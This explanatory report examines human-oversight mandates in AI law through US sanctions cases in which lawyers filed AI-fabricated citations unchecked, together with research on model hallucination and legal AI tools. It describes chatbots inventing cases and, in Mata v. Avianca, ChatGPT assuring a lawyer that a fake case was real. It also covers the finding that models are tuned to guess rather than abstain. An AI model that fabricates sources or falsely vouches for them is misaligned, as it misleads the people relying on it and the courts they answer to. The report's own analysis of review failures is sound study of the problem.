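# Human oversight requirements in AI law and the evidence of unchecked AI citations

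## What an oversight mandate is and what an unchecked AI citation is

Human oversight is one of the most common safeguards in AI law. Legislators and judges who worry about AI mistakes often require a person to look at an AI system's output before it takes effect, or apply lighter rules if someone does. This report calls such a rule an oversight mandate and calls the person the reviewer, whatever term the law uses. Oversight mandates cover hiring software in the European Union, automated decisions about credit, and briefs that American lawyers draft with chatbots, and all of them rest on the assumption that the reviewer will actually review the output.

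Court files since 2023 cast doubt on that assumption. Lawyers, and later judges and government contractors, have put their names to documents containing references that an AI system made up and that they could have checked but did not. *Mata v. Avianca*, in the federal court in Manhattan, made the problem famous. It is unusually well documented because the judge questioned the lawyers under oath.

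### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying that a metal serving cart had struck his knee on a flight from El Salvador to New York. Avianca asked the court to dismiss the claim as too late under the Montreal Convention, a treaty that governs claims against airlines. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted cases holding that an airline's bankruptcy pauses the time limit for suing. He normally worked in state courts, and his firm's research service gave him only limited access to federal decisions. So he turned to ChatGPT, which he had never used and took for a "super search engine". Judge P. Kevin Castel found in *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (2023) that Schwartz first asked for an argument and got one that cited no cases. Schwartz then asked for case law, specific holdings and more cases, and the chatbot produced them.

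Schwartz was not admitted to practice in that court, so Peter LoDuca, a colleague of more than twenty-five years, signed the filing under penalty of perjury and submitted it on March 1, 2023. LoDuca read it first but opened none of the cases it cited. He later testified that he was "basically looking for a flow" and for large grammatical errors.

Two weeks later, Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not find most of the decisions, and that the few they could find did not support Mata's points. LoDuca forwarded this reply to Schwartz without reading it, and neither of them withdrew anything. The court searched for the missing decisions and could not find them either, and in April it ordered LoDuca to produce copies.

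On April 25 he filed a set of excerpts from ChatGPT. One "decision", *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, begins as a claim over one man's death and then becomes another man's complaint that the airline kept him off an overbooked flight. Anyone who read the opening passages could have seen that something was wrong. LoDuca looked the affidavit over and signed it. By then Schwartz had searched for the full text of *Varghese* and failed to find it, which he did not mention. He also asked ChatGPT whether the case was real and received the answer that it was, though his accounts of when he asked differ.

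Schwartz admitted the truth on May 25, after Castel had ordered LoDuca to show why he should not be sanctioned. On June 22 Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm jointly. He also ordered them to write to Mata and to each judge falsely named as the author of one of the six fake opinions. The amount is a poor guide to the penalty for an unchecked citation. Castel found that both men had acted in bad faith, partly because of what they told the court afterwards, and wrote that the record would look quite different if they had admitted the truth in March or April. But he could impose no more than deterrence required, and he counted the heavy publicity in the lawyers' favour.

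### Why a language model invents a case

Schwartz testified that he assumed ChatGPT was "finding that case somewhere", but a language model without a search tool generates likely strings of words, based on a very large body of training text, rather than looking cases up. American case citations have a rigid form (two names, a volume, a series, a page, a court, a year) that is easy for a model to learn. But which volume and page go with which names is close to arbitrary, so a model can't work them out from the form.

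Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, turn this intuition into a proof, with birthdays as their standard example. Suppose someone has to sort statements into true and false, where half of the pile is true and half consists of random errors. Any language model can do this job after a fashion: count a statement as true if the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. Where facts follow no pattern and the model has not seen them, it will sort badly. And a model that sorts badly must also generate errors:

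error rate when generating ≥ 2 × error rate when sorting − (number of valid statements ÷ number of possible errors) − a calibration term

The two subtractions are usually small. A birthday has 364 wrong answers for each right one, so the ratio hardly matters, and the calibration term, which measures how far the model's probabilities stray from real frequencies, should be small after the first stage of training. In a simple special case, the bound means that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Kalai and colleagues do not discuss court decisions, but a decision that appears once in the training text is much like such a birthday, except that it has many more possible wrong answers.

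Invention is still not inevitable, because a model that always replied "I don't know" would never invent anything. The second half of their explanation is that models guess because developers tune them to do well on tests, and most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A guess with a 10% chance of being right is then worth a tenth of a point on average, while a blank is worth zero. If tests deducted a point for a wrong answer, guessing would raise the expected score only when the model was more likely right than wrong.

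### Why tools that search first can still err

The obvious fix is to make the software look things up. Legal publishers did this with retrieval-augmented generation, in which the tool searches a database for documents that seem relevant and passes them to the language model with the question. LexisNexis advertised its linked citations as "100% hallucination-free".

Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested claims like this in *Hallucination-Free?*. They registered just over 200 legal questions in advance so that they couldn't select the ones the tools got wrong. Between March and May 2024 they ran the questions through three commercial products, and through GPT-4 without a database, and graded every answer by hand. Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI each gave false or misleading information about 17% of the time, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research did so 33% of the time.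 GPT-4 did worse than all three.

These rates are out of date, because they describe products from the spring of 2024, and LexisNexis had released a new version before the paper reached its June revision. They also count answers rather than citations, so one false statement makes the whole answer count as wrong. This put Westlaw at a disadvantage, since its answers averaged 350 words, against 219 for Lexis+ AI and 175 for Ask Practical Law AI. The 22 questions that rested on a false premise did not inflate the rates, because the tools were most accurate on those and less accurate on questions that resemble a lawyer's ordinary work.

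The reasons for the errors are less dated than the error rates. Search software mostly ranks documents by how similar their text is to the question, but legal authority depends on other things, like which court decided the case and whether a later court overruled it. Lexis+ AI, for example, presented a California rule as good law and supported it by citing the decision that had overturned it. When Magesh and colleagues asked the same tool for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who never existed, it offered a real case by a different judge. They guess that the search step matched the name of the plaintiff, a Mr. Luther.

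Even when the search finds the right document, the model can misinterpret it. One answer from Westlaw's tool gave the opposite of the Supreme Court's holding in *Robers v. United States*, and another presented a defendant's own announcement as the court's view.

### How often current models guess

Models have improved a great deal since then, though unevenly. The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark of factual recall in law, health, business and other fields. Its hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model did not get right, which also include those it declined or answered only in part. At the end of October 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, at 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%.

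In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came in at 59% at its maximum effort setting. Yet Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 answered more of the questions correctly. Accuracy and declining to guess are therefore separate properties, and a buyer who looks only at accuracy won't see how often a model guesses.

The 59% is the share of questions the model answered wrongly out of those it either answered wrongly or declined, not out of all questions. If a model gets 65 questions out of 100 right, gets 21 wrong and declines 14, its hallucination rate is 21 out of 35, or 60%, but only about a fifth of its responses are false. A recall test also doesn't measure how many fake cases end up in briefs, where the software may well have searched a database first. For oversight law, the narrower point is that a reviewer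 still cannot count on the model to flag what it does not know, and that the number of errors to catch depends heavily on which model someone chose.

### What checking a citation involves

These filings contain two kinds of defective citation. A fabricated citation refers to a source that does not exist, or quotes words that the source does not contain. An unsupported citation refers to a real source that does not say what the writer cites it for. An unchecked AI citation is a citation of either kind that AI produced and someone submitted without anyone checking it against the source.

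In *Mata*, the plaintiff's filing cited some real decisions as well as the six invented ones. Castel noted that only one of the real decisions fully supported the point it was cited for, and one other did so in part.

A reviewer can catch an invented case by looking it up. Schwartz knew of free websites where he could enter a citation and read the decision. The reviewer has to compare the name as well as the number, because the volume and page given for *Varghese* lead to a real but unrelated case, *J.D. v. Azar*. Catching an invented quotation takes a little longer, because the reviewer has to open the decision and search for the words. Asking the chatbot whether the case exists is not a check, because it doesn't compare the citation with any source.

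An unsupported citation passes all of these tests. To catch it, according to Magesh and colleagues, a reviewer has to read and understand the source, judge its authority, and compare it with the claim. They consider such errors potentially more dangerous than invented cases because the errors are harder to spot. The reviewer also has to know the field. A clerk with a database login could have found that *Varghese* was invented, but probably would not have noticed that a tool had reversed the holding of *Robers*.

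### The three forms of an oversight mandate

Lawmakers have written oversight mandates in three legal forms:

- A duty to review. Article 14 of the EU AI Act, for instance, requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems effectively while those systems are in use.
- An exemption earned by reviewing. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts important decisions about people that rest solely on automated processing, so a company that involves a person in earnest escapes the restriction.
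- A signed statement that review took place. Some American judges make lawyers certify that they checked whatever an AI tool wrote.

A single rule can require both an inquiry and a certification. Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, under which Castel sanctioned the *Mata* lawyers, provides that a lawyer who presents a paper to the court certifies, after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", that its legal arguments have a basis in law. The rule is decades older than chatbots and does not mention AI. LoDuca's signature met only the certification requirement.

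His reading of the filing is an example of nominal review, in which a person is present or signs but does not examine the output. Castel wrote that an inadequate inquiry might merely have been unreasonable, but that signing after no inquiry was an act of bad faith.

Schwartz's failure looks different because he ran a check, did not find the case, and relied on the chatbot anyway. He testified that he thought the case might be unpublished or hard to access. This resembles automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. The label needs some caution, because Castel did not believe all of this account and concluded that Schwartz had consciously avoided learning the truth. LoDuca trusted an old colleague rather than a machine, so review can be nominal without any automation bias.

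The two lawyers had some of what a reviewer needs. The court had given them an extra month to respond to Avianca's motion, and LoDuca, as the only attorney of record, could have refused to sign. But Schwartz did not know federal law and could not open most federal cases, and the signature did not show whether anyone had read the cited cases. A drafter who wants a real check therefore has to do more than name a reviewer, and must decide what the rule should say about the reviewer's competence, time and authority, and about proof that the review took place.

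## How checks on AI citations failed in courts, judges' chambers and government

In *Mata*, one lawyer wrote the filing and another signed it. Many later cases involved more people, and some of those people were there to vouch for someone else's work. When a lawyer from another state wants to appear in a single case, many American federal courts require a local lawyer to join the case and sign the visitor's filings. This arrangement is much older than AI, but when the visitor drafts with a chatbot, the local lawyer is reviewing AI output, often without knowing it.

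### Signing for someone else

In June 2026 Judge Sharion Aycock of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi sanctioned all four lawyers, two from each side, in *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*. The case arose from a Louisiana lawyer's claim against the city over legal fees. Each side had an out-of-state lawyer who wrote the briefs and a Mississippi lawyer whose signature also appeared on them. Aycock could not find six of the cases they cited, two in a brief for Withers and four in briefs for the city. All four lawyers learned from her December 2025 order that their filings contained invented cases, and there is no sign that either side had noticed the other's invented cases.

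Neither of the two Mississippi lawyers knew that their co-counsel was using AI. Shauncey Ridgeway, for Withers, received the drafts and discussed their substance with co-counsel Kathleen Wilson, who wrote them, but did not look up the citations. Mark McClinton, for the city, did not see the filings before they were submitted and did not read them when the court's system notified him of them. He had let his co-counsel, Kathryn Williams, put his signature on earlier documents he had not read, and she kept doing so.

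Both could have refused to sign. The court's rules bar an out-of-state lawyer from appearing without a resident lawyer, who remains responsible for the conduct of the case. They were also well able to check the citations. After the judge's order, Ridgeway had every citation in Withers's Mississippi filings analyzed and found further errors, including a fake quotation. Aycock concluded that the two had been careless rather than dishonest. She fined them $1,000 each, removed them from the case, and called the episode a prime example of the risk of serving as a "rubberstamp".

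Aycock was harder on the two drafters. Wilson, who practises alone, had used a program called First Drafts for about six months and said she did not know what a hallucinated case was. Aycock did not believe her. Wilson certainly knew by March 2026, two months after apologizing to Aycock in person, when she filed two documents in a Louisiana bankruptcy court that cited nonexistent cases and statutes. She admitted there too that she had not verified the AI's work.

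Williams, a partner at a Texas firm, had used research software that she first said covered the states where her firm normally worked, which did not include Mississippi. When Aycock expressed concern about this, Williams said the tool was supposed to cover the whole region. She also stressed that her statements of the law were correct even though the cases were fake, but Aycock gave her no credit for that. Aycock barred both drafters from appearing in her court for two years and fined Wilson $2,500 and Williams $3,500.

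### Five signatures and no check

Extra signatures help little if each signer relies on another. In July 2025, five lawyers put their names to two briefs for Lexos Media, a patent owner suing Overstock. Judge Julie Robinson later made each of them explain under penalty of perjury what they had done. As a result, *Lexos Media IP, LLC v. Overstock.com, Inc* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas, gives an unusually full account of how a whole team failed.

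Sandeep Seth, who had practised law for over thirty years, wrote most of the text. He asked ChatGPT for cases that suited his facts. Later he told it to act as a judge and write an order in his favour, with supporting case law. Robinson listed eleven items in one brief alone that were invented, misquoted or misdescribed. One case did not exist, and its number belonged to a Social Security appeal that Robinson herself had handled. Other cited decisions were real but undermined his argument. The brief cited *Liquid Dynamics* to show that courts may admit an expert who relied on a partly incorrect reading of a patent, but the appeals court in that case had upheld the exclusion of expert evidence because it relied on an incorrect reading.

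None of the other four caught any of this:

- Christopher Joe, the lead lawyer, never opened either brief.
- Kenneth Kula, a senior lawyer at Joe's firm, did not read them either, and was on holiday abroad when they went in.
- Michael Doell, an associate at the same firm, added exhibit numbers to Seth's draft and suggested small typographical changes.
- David Cooper, the local lawyer in Kansas, received the drafts on the day they were due. He read both in full but looked up none of the citations, because none of them drew his attention.

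Cooper had caught a faulty citation in an earlier draft in the same case, which helps to explain why he missed these. The earlier citation was incomplete, and a careful reader can see that on the page. Citations from a language model usually look complete even when they are invented, so Cooper's method, which works for human mistakes, did not reveal them.

Joe and Kula argued that their firm banned AI for drafting court documents and that they had no reason to suspect Seth of using it. But Seth worked at a different firm, so the ban did not apply to him. The ban may have done harm if it made Joe and Kula feel there was nothing to check. Robinson replied that they "did not have to sign the documents". She also doubted that a ban without training, enforcement or a verification procedure would prevent a repeat. She fined Seth $5,000, Joe and Kula $3,000 each, and Cooper $1,000.

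### Checking a superior's work

Robinson did not fine Doell. He had broken Rule 11 by signing, as the others had, but she thought his superiors had put him in an "untenable position". Nobody had asked him to review the law in Seth's draft, and he would have had to second-guess a co-counsel with decades more experience. He could in theory have refused to sign, but it's hard to see a junior associate doing so without a supervisor's support, and one of his supervisors was abroad while the other had no part in the briefs.

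Rank also mattered in *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), a case in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama, though the lowest-ranking lawyer involved was not a beginner. Butler Snow, a large law firm, was defending a former head of Alabama's prison system against a prisoner's lawsuit. William Cranford drafted two motions and sent them to his supervisors, Matthew Reeves and William Lunsford. Reeves returned them with citations from ChatGPT that he had not looked up, five of which were false. Cranford checked Reeves's additions for grammar and typos, then filed both motions.

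Cranford told Judge Anna Manasco that he normally checks his supervisors' revisions against the facts of the case, which he tends to know better than they do, but doesn't check the citations they add. A more experienced supervisor usually reviews a draft to catch mistakes, but here the supervisor introduced them, and the only person left to catch them was a subordinate who did not regard that as his job. Reeves's edits to the first motion were marked as changes, so Cranford could easily have seen what needed checking, but the edits to the second motion were unmarked. Cranford sent the second motion back to both supervisors for final approval and received no further revisions.

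Reeves admitted that he knew the firm restricted the use of AI and that he had not complied. Manasco thought that fines and reprimands were no longer deterring anyone. She removed Reeves, Cranford and Lunsford from the case, reprimanded them publicly and referred them to the state bar. The ABA Journal's *5 hallucinated cases lead federal judge to kick 3 Butler Snow lawyers* reports that she did not sanction Butler Snow because she found that the firm had acted reasonably to prevent this kind of misconduct.

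In a Philadelphia case of January 2026, two lawyers failed to check a memorandum that contained at least eight invented citations. A new lawyer had prepared it under the supervision of a senior lawyer in New York, who did not read the cited cases before asking her local co-counsel to sign and file it. He did so, also without checking. According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania, the senior lawyer never explained why she had skipped such a basic step, and she fired the new lawyer. Bloomberg Law's *Two More Lawyers Punished for AI Misuse, Including $4,000 Fine* (2026) reports that one lawyer had to pay $4,000 to a legal services nonprofit and the other had to share his firm's new AI policy with a local lawyers' group.

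### When nobody has the job

Work that passes between organizations can go unchecked even when neither side outranks the other. In *Lacey v. State Farm*, a large team from two firms, Ellis George and K&L Gates, represented the plaintiff. A lawyer at Ellis George used several AI tools to outline a brief and sent the outline to K&L Gates, where lawyers worked the material into the brief. In May 2025, the special master (an outsider whom a court appoints to handle part of a case) found that apparently nobody at either firm had checked the research before filing (U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, 2025).

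Nine of the 27 citations were wrong, according to Above the Law's *Law Firms Use Artificial Intelligence To Earn Very Real 31K Sanction* (2025). Handing over an outline in this way is particularly risky because its author may regard it as raw material that someone will check later, while the recipient may take it for finished research.

The special master ordered the two firms to pay $31,100 between them but sanctioned no individual lawyer, calling the affair a "collective debacle", the ABA Journal reports. In the Lexos case, by contrast, Robinson held that lawyers cannot delegate their duty under Rule 11, so all five signers should have checked and all five were in breach.

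Robinson's reading is stricter and in principle leaves no gap, but it did not produce a check either. Seth had "ultimate responsibility" for the briefs within the Lexos team, and his colleagues seem to have taken this to mean they had no responsibility. A rule that gives the same task to five people may need to specify which of them will look up the cited cases.

### How much a lack of time explains

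Reviewers often blamed a lack of time, with mixed results. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports on three lawyers who filed a brief with AI-invented authorities in Delaware. A federal magistrate judge found that all three had violated rules of professional conduct, but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two. The third, the local lawyer, said he had received the brief at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors.

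It isn't clear which of these two things saved him from a fine. Cooper, in Kansas, also received his drafts late and took responsibility, yet he paid $1,000. Both local lawyers broke the rules by signing, however late the drafts arrived. A local lawyer in this position can insist on seeing drafts earlier, ask for an extension or decline to sign. Cooper's firm has since started work on a policy that will require its lawyers to check every citation when they act as local counsel.

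The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Indiana (2025) was less sympathetic to a lawyer who had filed a nonexistent citation under a shortened deadline. The court found the fake and ruled on the dispute two days after the last brief arrived, which was less time than the lawyer had to write the brief. This is a fair answer when the cited case does not exist, since looking it up is quick. It would be less fair if the brief had misread a real decision.

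Seth had the most serious excuse. His mother and aunt were both in hospital when he wrote the briefs, and both died within weeks. Robinson accepted that this had affected him badly. But she pointed out that a dying relative would have been good cause for an extension, which nobody on the team requested, and that his several co-counsel could have helped if he had told them.

### Reviewers who thought they had checked

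Seth also said that he had meant to check the citations before filing but did not, either because he thought he already had or because of his state of mind. This could be a convenient excuse, but a lawyer in another patent case described a similar lapse, and he had reported his own error before anyone else found it.

That lawyer, at a small firm, used an AI system called Strongsuit to outline and draft a brief. Choe-Groves recounts in *Disruptive Resources, LLC v. Ballistic Barrier Products Inc* that the lawyer jumped from section to section as he edited and believed he had read the whole draft. He had missed a one-page section that argued for a different reading of the patent from the one his client had been defending. This was not a citation failure, because the brief contained no invented cases, but the same incomplete check could just as easily have missed one.

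The parties' letter to the court listed errors in three sections, so one skipped page may not account for all of them. The other side had spent time answering arguments that the lawyer never meant to make. In August 2026, Judge Choe-Groves declined to sanction him, mainly because he had disclosed the errors quickly and had not been evasive. He had started checking but had no record of which parts he had finished, and he skipped the final read-through that would have made a record unnecessary.

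### What the lawyers knew about the tools

Some drafters probably did not understand what they were using. Seth told the court that he had never used ChatGPT before. In *Versant Funding LLC v. Teras*, a Florida case of May 2025, the out-of-state lawyer was also new to using AI for legal work, and neither he nor the local counsel who filed the response checked it. At a hearing in Connecticut that September, another lawyer complained that he had "trusted a tool", according to Law360's *Judge Warns Fake AI Cites May Need 'Eye-Catching Sanction'* (2025). These explanations call for some caution because the lawyers were facing sanctions, and not understanding a tool sounds better than choosing not to check its output.

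Trusting a source is sometimes reasonable. In *Gharavi v. Google*, a case in the researcher Charlotin's database, a filing cited a Wisconsin criminal case that did not exist. In January 2026, the judge refused to impose sanctions because the mistake was inadvertent and came from relying on Bloomberg Law. Judges have been much less forgiving of lawyers who relied on a chatbot, and by 2026 they mostly treated the risk of doing so as common knowledge.

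Many of the drafters had AI policies, training or an earlier warning to guide them. Williams's firm had a written policy that required its lawyers to verify the software's output independently, and most of the training courses she attended in 2025 had touched on AI. *When AI Policies Fail* (Artigliere, 2025) describes the written policies and AI committee at Butler Snow, where Reeves helped to lead his practice group. The Daily Record (2026) reports that two managing partners in Maryland, Donald Quinn and Katherine Patton, filed briefs with invented quotations months after a threat of sanctions over similar errors in Washington. By the time they promised to stop using an AI tool to revise documents that contained citations, they had filed at least five briefs that opponents or judges would later flag.

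Policies and warnings did not reliably get people to check citations, even the people who ran the firms. These cases can't show how often such policies succeed, because courts don't issue sanctions orders over citations that lawyers checked and removed before filing. They do show that a policy depends on someone noticing when a lawyer ignores it, and at these firms nobody noticed until an outsider complained.

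Ridgeway, McClinton, Cooper and Cranford did not know that AI had been used on the draft. Knowing might have made them more suspicious, but they had a duty to check either way, and the judges gave this excuse little weight. Seth knew that he had used ChatGPT and had not verified the results, and he let his four colleagues add their names without telling them.

### Who found the errors

Most of the people who caught these citations were outsiders with some reason to doubt them. The prisoner's lawyers found the fakes in *Johnson*, and Overstock's lawyers found those in the Lexos briefs and listed them in a table. The courts themselves found the fakes in the Mississippi, Indiana and Delaware cases.

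Opposing lawyers and courts do not reliably catch false citations, however. Overstock's table sat in the file for months. The docket entry gave no sign of an accusation of misconduct, so Robinson found the table only when she turned to the motions. In *Noland v. Land of the Free*, the opposing lawyers apparently did not notice the fabricated citations until the California Court of Appeal raised the matter. The court fined the lawyer who had filed them $10,000 but refused to award attorney fees to the other side, according to the ABA Journal. That refusal gives opponents a financial reason to check citations, although they have no formal duty to review the other side's work.

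An opponent who reports false citations may be criticized for it. In *Leiske v. Kidd*, a July 2026 decision posted on the Delaware Courts website, the defendants told the Court of Chancery about nonexistent citations and misrepresentations in the plaintiffs' brief. The plaintiffs' lawyer replied that the authorities were real and supported the arguments, criticized the defendants for not raising the errors privately first, and accused them of seeking a "litigation advantage".

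### Judges and government lawyers

Judges' own rulings have even fewer checks. Rule 11 covers papers that lawyers and parties present to a court but not judges' opinions, which the parties usually see only once they are in force. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reports that Senator Chuck Grassley, the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, criticized two judges for publishing faulty rulings that resulted from AI hallucinations. In a passage that Choe-Groves quotes, a federal appeals court wrote of missteps by everyone from junior lawyers "to judges themselves" and cited February 2026 guidance that federal judges should verify AI output.

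Government bodies appear in these cases mostly as clients. Butler Snow was working for Alabama under public contracts and, according to Artigliere, had received more than $40 million from the state since 2020. A client that pays that much could demand proof that someone checks the citations, or hire another firm. Manasco observed in *Johnson v. Dunn* that modest sanctions have little effect when the client, here a state agency, learns of the misconduct and keeps the lawyer.

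Government lawyers have also come under suspicion. Charlotin's database lists *Kjoller v. California*, in which a prosecutor's filing contained one invented case and two misrepresentations of the law. A California appeals court demanded an explanation in January 2026. The database marks AI use in the case as implied, so it is weaker evidence than cases in which lawyers admitted using AI.

### What was missing in each case

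The table sorts reviewers individually rather than by case, because lawyers who signed the same brief often failed for different reasons. "The will to check" covers people who could have checked but did not, though nothing in particular prevented them. A few entries are debatable. Cooper was short of time but did not ask for more, and Cranford could have looked up the citations whether or not anyone had told him to. Only Doell has a good claim to have lacked the power to refuse, although he formally had it.

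| What was missing | Reviewer | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the tool | Seth, drafter, *Lexos* | Said he was using ChatGPT for the first time and did not understand the risk |
| Knowledge of the tool | Out-of-state drafter, *Versant* | Had never used AI for legal work |
| Time | Local counsel, Delaware case in Law360 | Received the brief at the last minute |
| Time | Cooper, local counsel, *Lexos* | Received the drafts on the due date and read them without looking up citations |
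| A clear assignment | Both firms, *Lacey* | Passed on an AI-generated outline that neither firm checked |
| A clear assignment | Cranford, drafter and filer, *Johnson* | Did not normally check citations that his supervisors added |
| Power to refuse | Doell, associate, *Lexos* | Made small edits to a senior lawyer's draft, with no instruction to review the law |
| The will to check | Joe and Kula, senior lawyers, *Lexos* | Let their names go on briefs they had not read |
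| The will to check | Ridgeway and McClinton, local counsel, *Withers* | Ridgeway discussed the drafts but skipped the citations; McClinton let his co-counsel sign for him |
| The will to check | Williams, drafter, *Withers*; Reeves, supervisor, *Johnson* | Ignored firm policies that they knew about |
| The will to check | Wilson, drafter, *Withers* | Pleaded ignorance, then filed more unchecked AI work two months after the hearing |
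| The will to check | Supervisor, Eastern District of Pennsylvania | Gave no reason for not reading the cases |
| None of these | Drafter, *Disruptive Resources* | Lost track of which sections he had edited |

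## What these failures show about human review, and what they do not

Cases like these invite a conclusion about oversight mandates in general. If lawyers do not look up the decisions in briefs that carry their own names, a recruiter may be no likelier to question a hiring score. Spelled out, the argument has five steps:

1. The people who should have checked the citations were qualified professionals who could refuse to sign and faced penalties.
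2. A reviewer can quickly check against a public record whether a source exists.
3. Fabricated citations still got through repeatedly.
4. So qualification, the power to refuse and liability do not by themselves secure a check.
5. Where no record settles whether an AI output is right, review should fail at least as often.

Everything before the last step is sound, with some corrections. But nobody knows how often reviewers of AI citations fail, so it is hard to predict how often reviewers of other things will fail.

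### Which of the filers were professionals

Most figures on unchecked AI citations come from a database that Charlotin, who teaches at HEC Paris, started in April 2025. Robert reports in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026) that it held 2,334 cases in late November 2026. Charlotin finds cases through referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction. He includes a decision if the court found or implied that someone had relied on false material from an AI system, and usually leaves out cases where only an opponent alleged this. Most entries from January 2026 mark the AI use as implied, so some may be ordinary human mistakes.

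The total overstates the evidence about professionals, because most of the filers had no lawyer. *Confronting the Hard Numbers Behind Lawyers, AI, and Phantom Precedents* (Langham, 2026) attributes 713 of the American entries from the start of 2025 to July 27, 2026 to self-represented people and 464 to lawyers. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026), by the barrister Lee, covers 100 confirmed or suspected incidents in Britain. Lee provisionally attributes 64% to litigants in person and 18% to lawyers, with the rest mixed or unclear.

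The fullest account of the lawyers is Pfefferkorn's Stanford analysis, *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* Pfefferkorn downloaded the American entries in October 2025, set aside 160 cases with self-represented filers, and read the court orders in the remaining 114. These cases involved 129 firms and public bodies, of which 65 were lawyers practising alone and 51 were firms of 2 to 25 lawyers, together 90% of the total. The faulty filing came from the plaintiff's side in 56% of cases and from the defence in 31%. The AI tool was named in only 34 cases, 18 of which involved ChatGPT.

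The 90% figure does not show that lawyers at small firms are more careless, because small practices dominate the American legal profession, as Pfefferkorn notes, and the sample has no comparison group of lawyers who used AI without getting into trouble. Lawyers who practise alone usually draft, check and sign the same document, so many of these cases test whether professionals check their own AI-assisted work. Many oversight mandates rely on a second person to catch the first person's errors, and only cases like *Lexos* and *Withers* test whether that happens.

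The lawyers did face penalties, but these were less certain than the famous cases suggest. By Langham's count, judges imposed monetary sanctions in 97 of the 524 American cases of 2025, or 19%, and referred 59 matters to disciplinary authorities. In 2026 they had imposed monetary sanctions in 58 of 668 cases by late July, or 9%, though some of those cases were probably still open. These numbers include self-represented filers, whom judges often let off with a warning, so the rate for lawyers is presumably higher. Even so, a lawyer who doesn't check citations faces a fine only if someone notices an error and the judge then decides to impose one. The cases are therefore evidence about liability as courts currently enforce it, and a near-certain penalty might work better.

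### How quick the check is

Looking up a case is as easy as the argument assumes, at least for the person filing the brief. The nonprofit Free Law Project offers free tools for checking AI's work against real court records (Hicks, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, 2026). But Liu, Stammbach and Henderson note in *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) that a case that does not exist can take significant time to verify. A search that finds nothing may only mean that the database is incomplete. This is a serious problem for a judge, who needs to be fairly sure before accusing a lawyer of inventing a case, whereas a lawyer who can't find a case can leave it out.

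Legal databases can also contain fake cases. After Castel attached the fake *Varghese* decision to his opinion in *Mata*, both Westlaw and Lexis added its full text and linked the citations inside it, which led to other fake cases. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that the publishers removed the text within days. By June 2026, both put warnings on decisions that discuss fake citations. This happened too late to mislead the *Mata* lawyers, and it doesn't excuse anyone else, but it shows why a reviewer has to open the source and check what kind of document it is.

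The claim about speed covers fabricated citations only, however, and the database also contains unsupported ones.

### The missing denominator

Fabricated citations repeatedly got through review, but the database does not establish how often, because it omits both the fabrications that lawyers removed before filing and those that no court noticed.

A simple formula shows how much this matters. The share of faulty drafts that reviewers let through is:

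miss rate = recorded cases ÷ (AI-assisted drafts × share of drafts with a fabrication × chance that a court notices and the case reaches the database)

This calculation uses the 208 American entries for 2025 that involved lawyers as the recorded cases and, for simplicity, treats them all as fabrications. Nobody knows the other three inputs, so it assumes that lawyers produced 200,000 AI-assisted drafts that year, that a tenth of them contained at least one fabrication, and that a faulty filing had an even chance of ending up in the database. Under these assumptions, lawyers caught about 98% of the 20,000 faulty drafts, and the other 416 were filed. The other rows of the table each change one assumption.

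| Scenario | AI-assisted drafts | Share with a fabrication | Chance of being recorded | Faulty drafts | Faulty filings | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 200,000 | 10% | 50% | 20,000 | 416 | 2% |
| Fewer AI-assisted drafts | 20,000 | 10% | 50% | 2,000 | 416 | 21% |
| More drafts with a fabrication | 200,000 | 50% | 50% | 100,000 | 416 | 0.4% |
| Courts record far fewer | 200,000 | 10% | 2% | 20,000 | 10,400 | 52% |

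The same 208 entries could result whether lawyers miss one faulty draft in 240 or half of them. The count does rule out some combinations of assumptions. For example, if there were only 20,000 drafts and each faulty filing had a 2% chance of being recorded, there would have to be more faulty filings than faulty drafts, which is impossible.

The range for fabrications comes from an experiment in which Liu and colleagues gave 92 legal drafting prompts to each of eight models that had been ChatGPT's free default between late 2023 and late 2025. They looked up the resulting citations, more than 8,000, and counted a citation as false if the case did not exist or its name did not match the reference. The share of false citations fell from around 25% for early models to 1.23% for a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1.

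Those are rates per citation, but the formula uses a rate per draft. The documents averaged about eleven citations. If a model invents each citation with probability *p*, independently of the others, the share of drafts with at least one fabrication is 1 − (1 − *p*)¹¹, which is 13% at the lower rate and 53% at the higher one. Real errors probably cluster in particular drafts, which would lower both figures. A tool that searches a case database first should also do better than these models.

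The number of AI-assisted drafts is even less certain. The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution* reports that researchers at MIT and the University of Southern California analyzed 4.5 million American federal civil suits filed since fiscal year 2005, which suggests roughly 200,000 a year. Each suit can generate many briefs, and state courts hear far more cases. The same article reports that one in five complaints (the documents that open a lawsuit) now contains AI-generated text. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that the benchmark cited for the accuracy of the AI detector behind that figure did not include legal writing.

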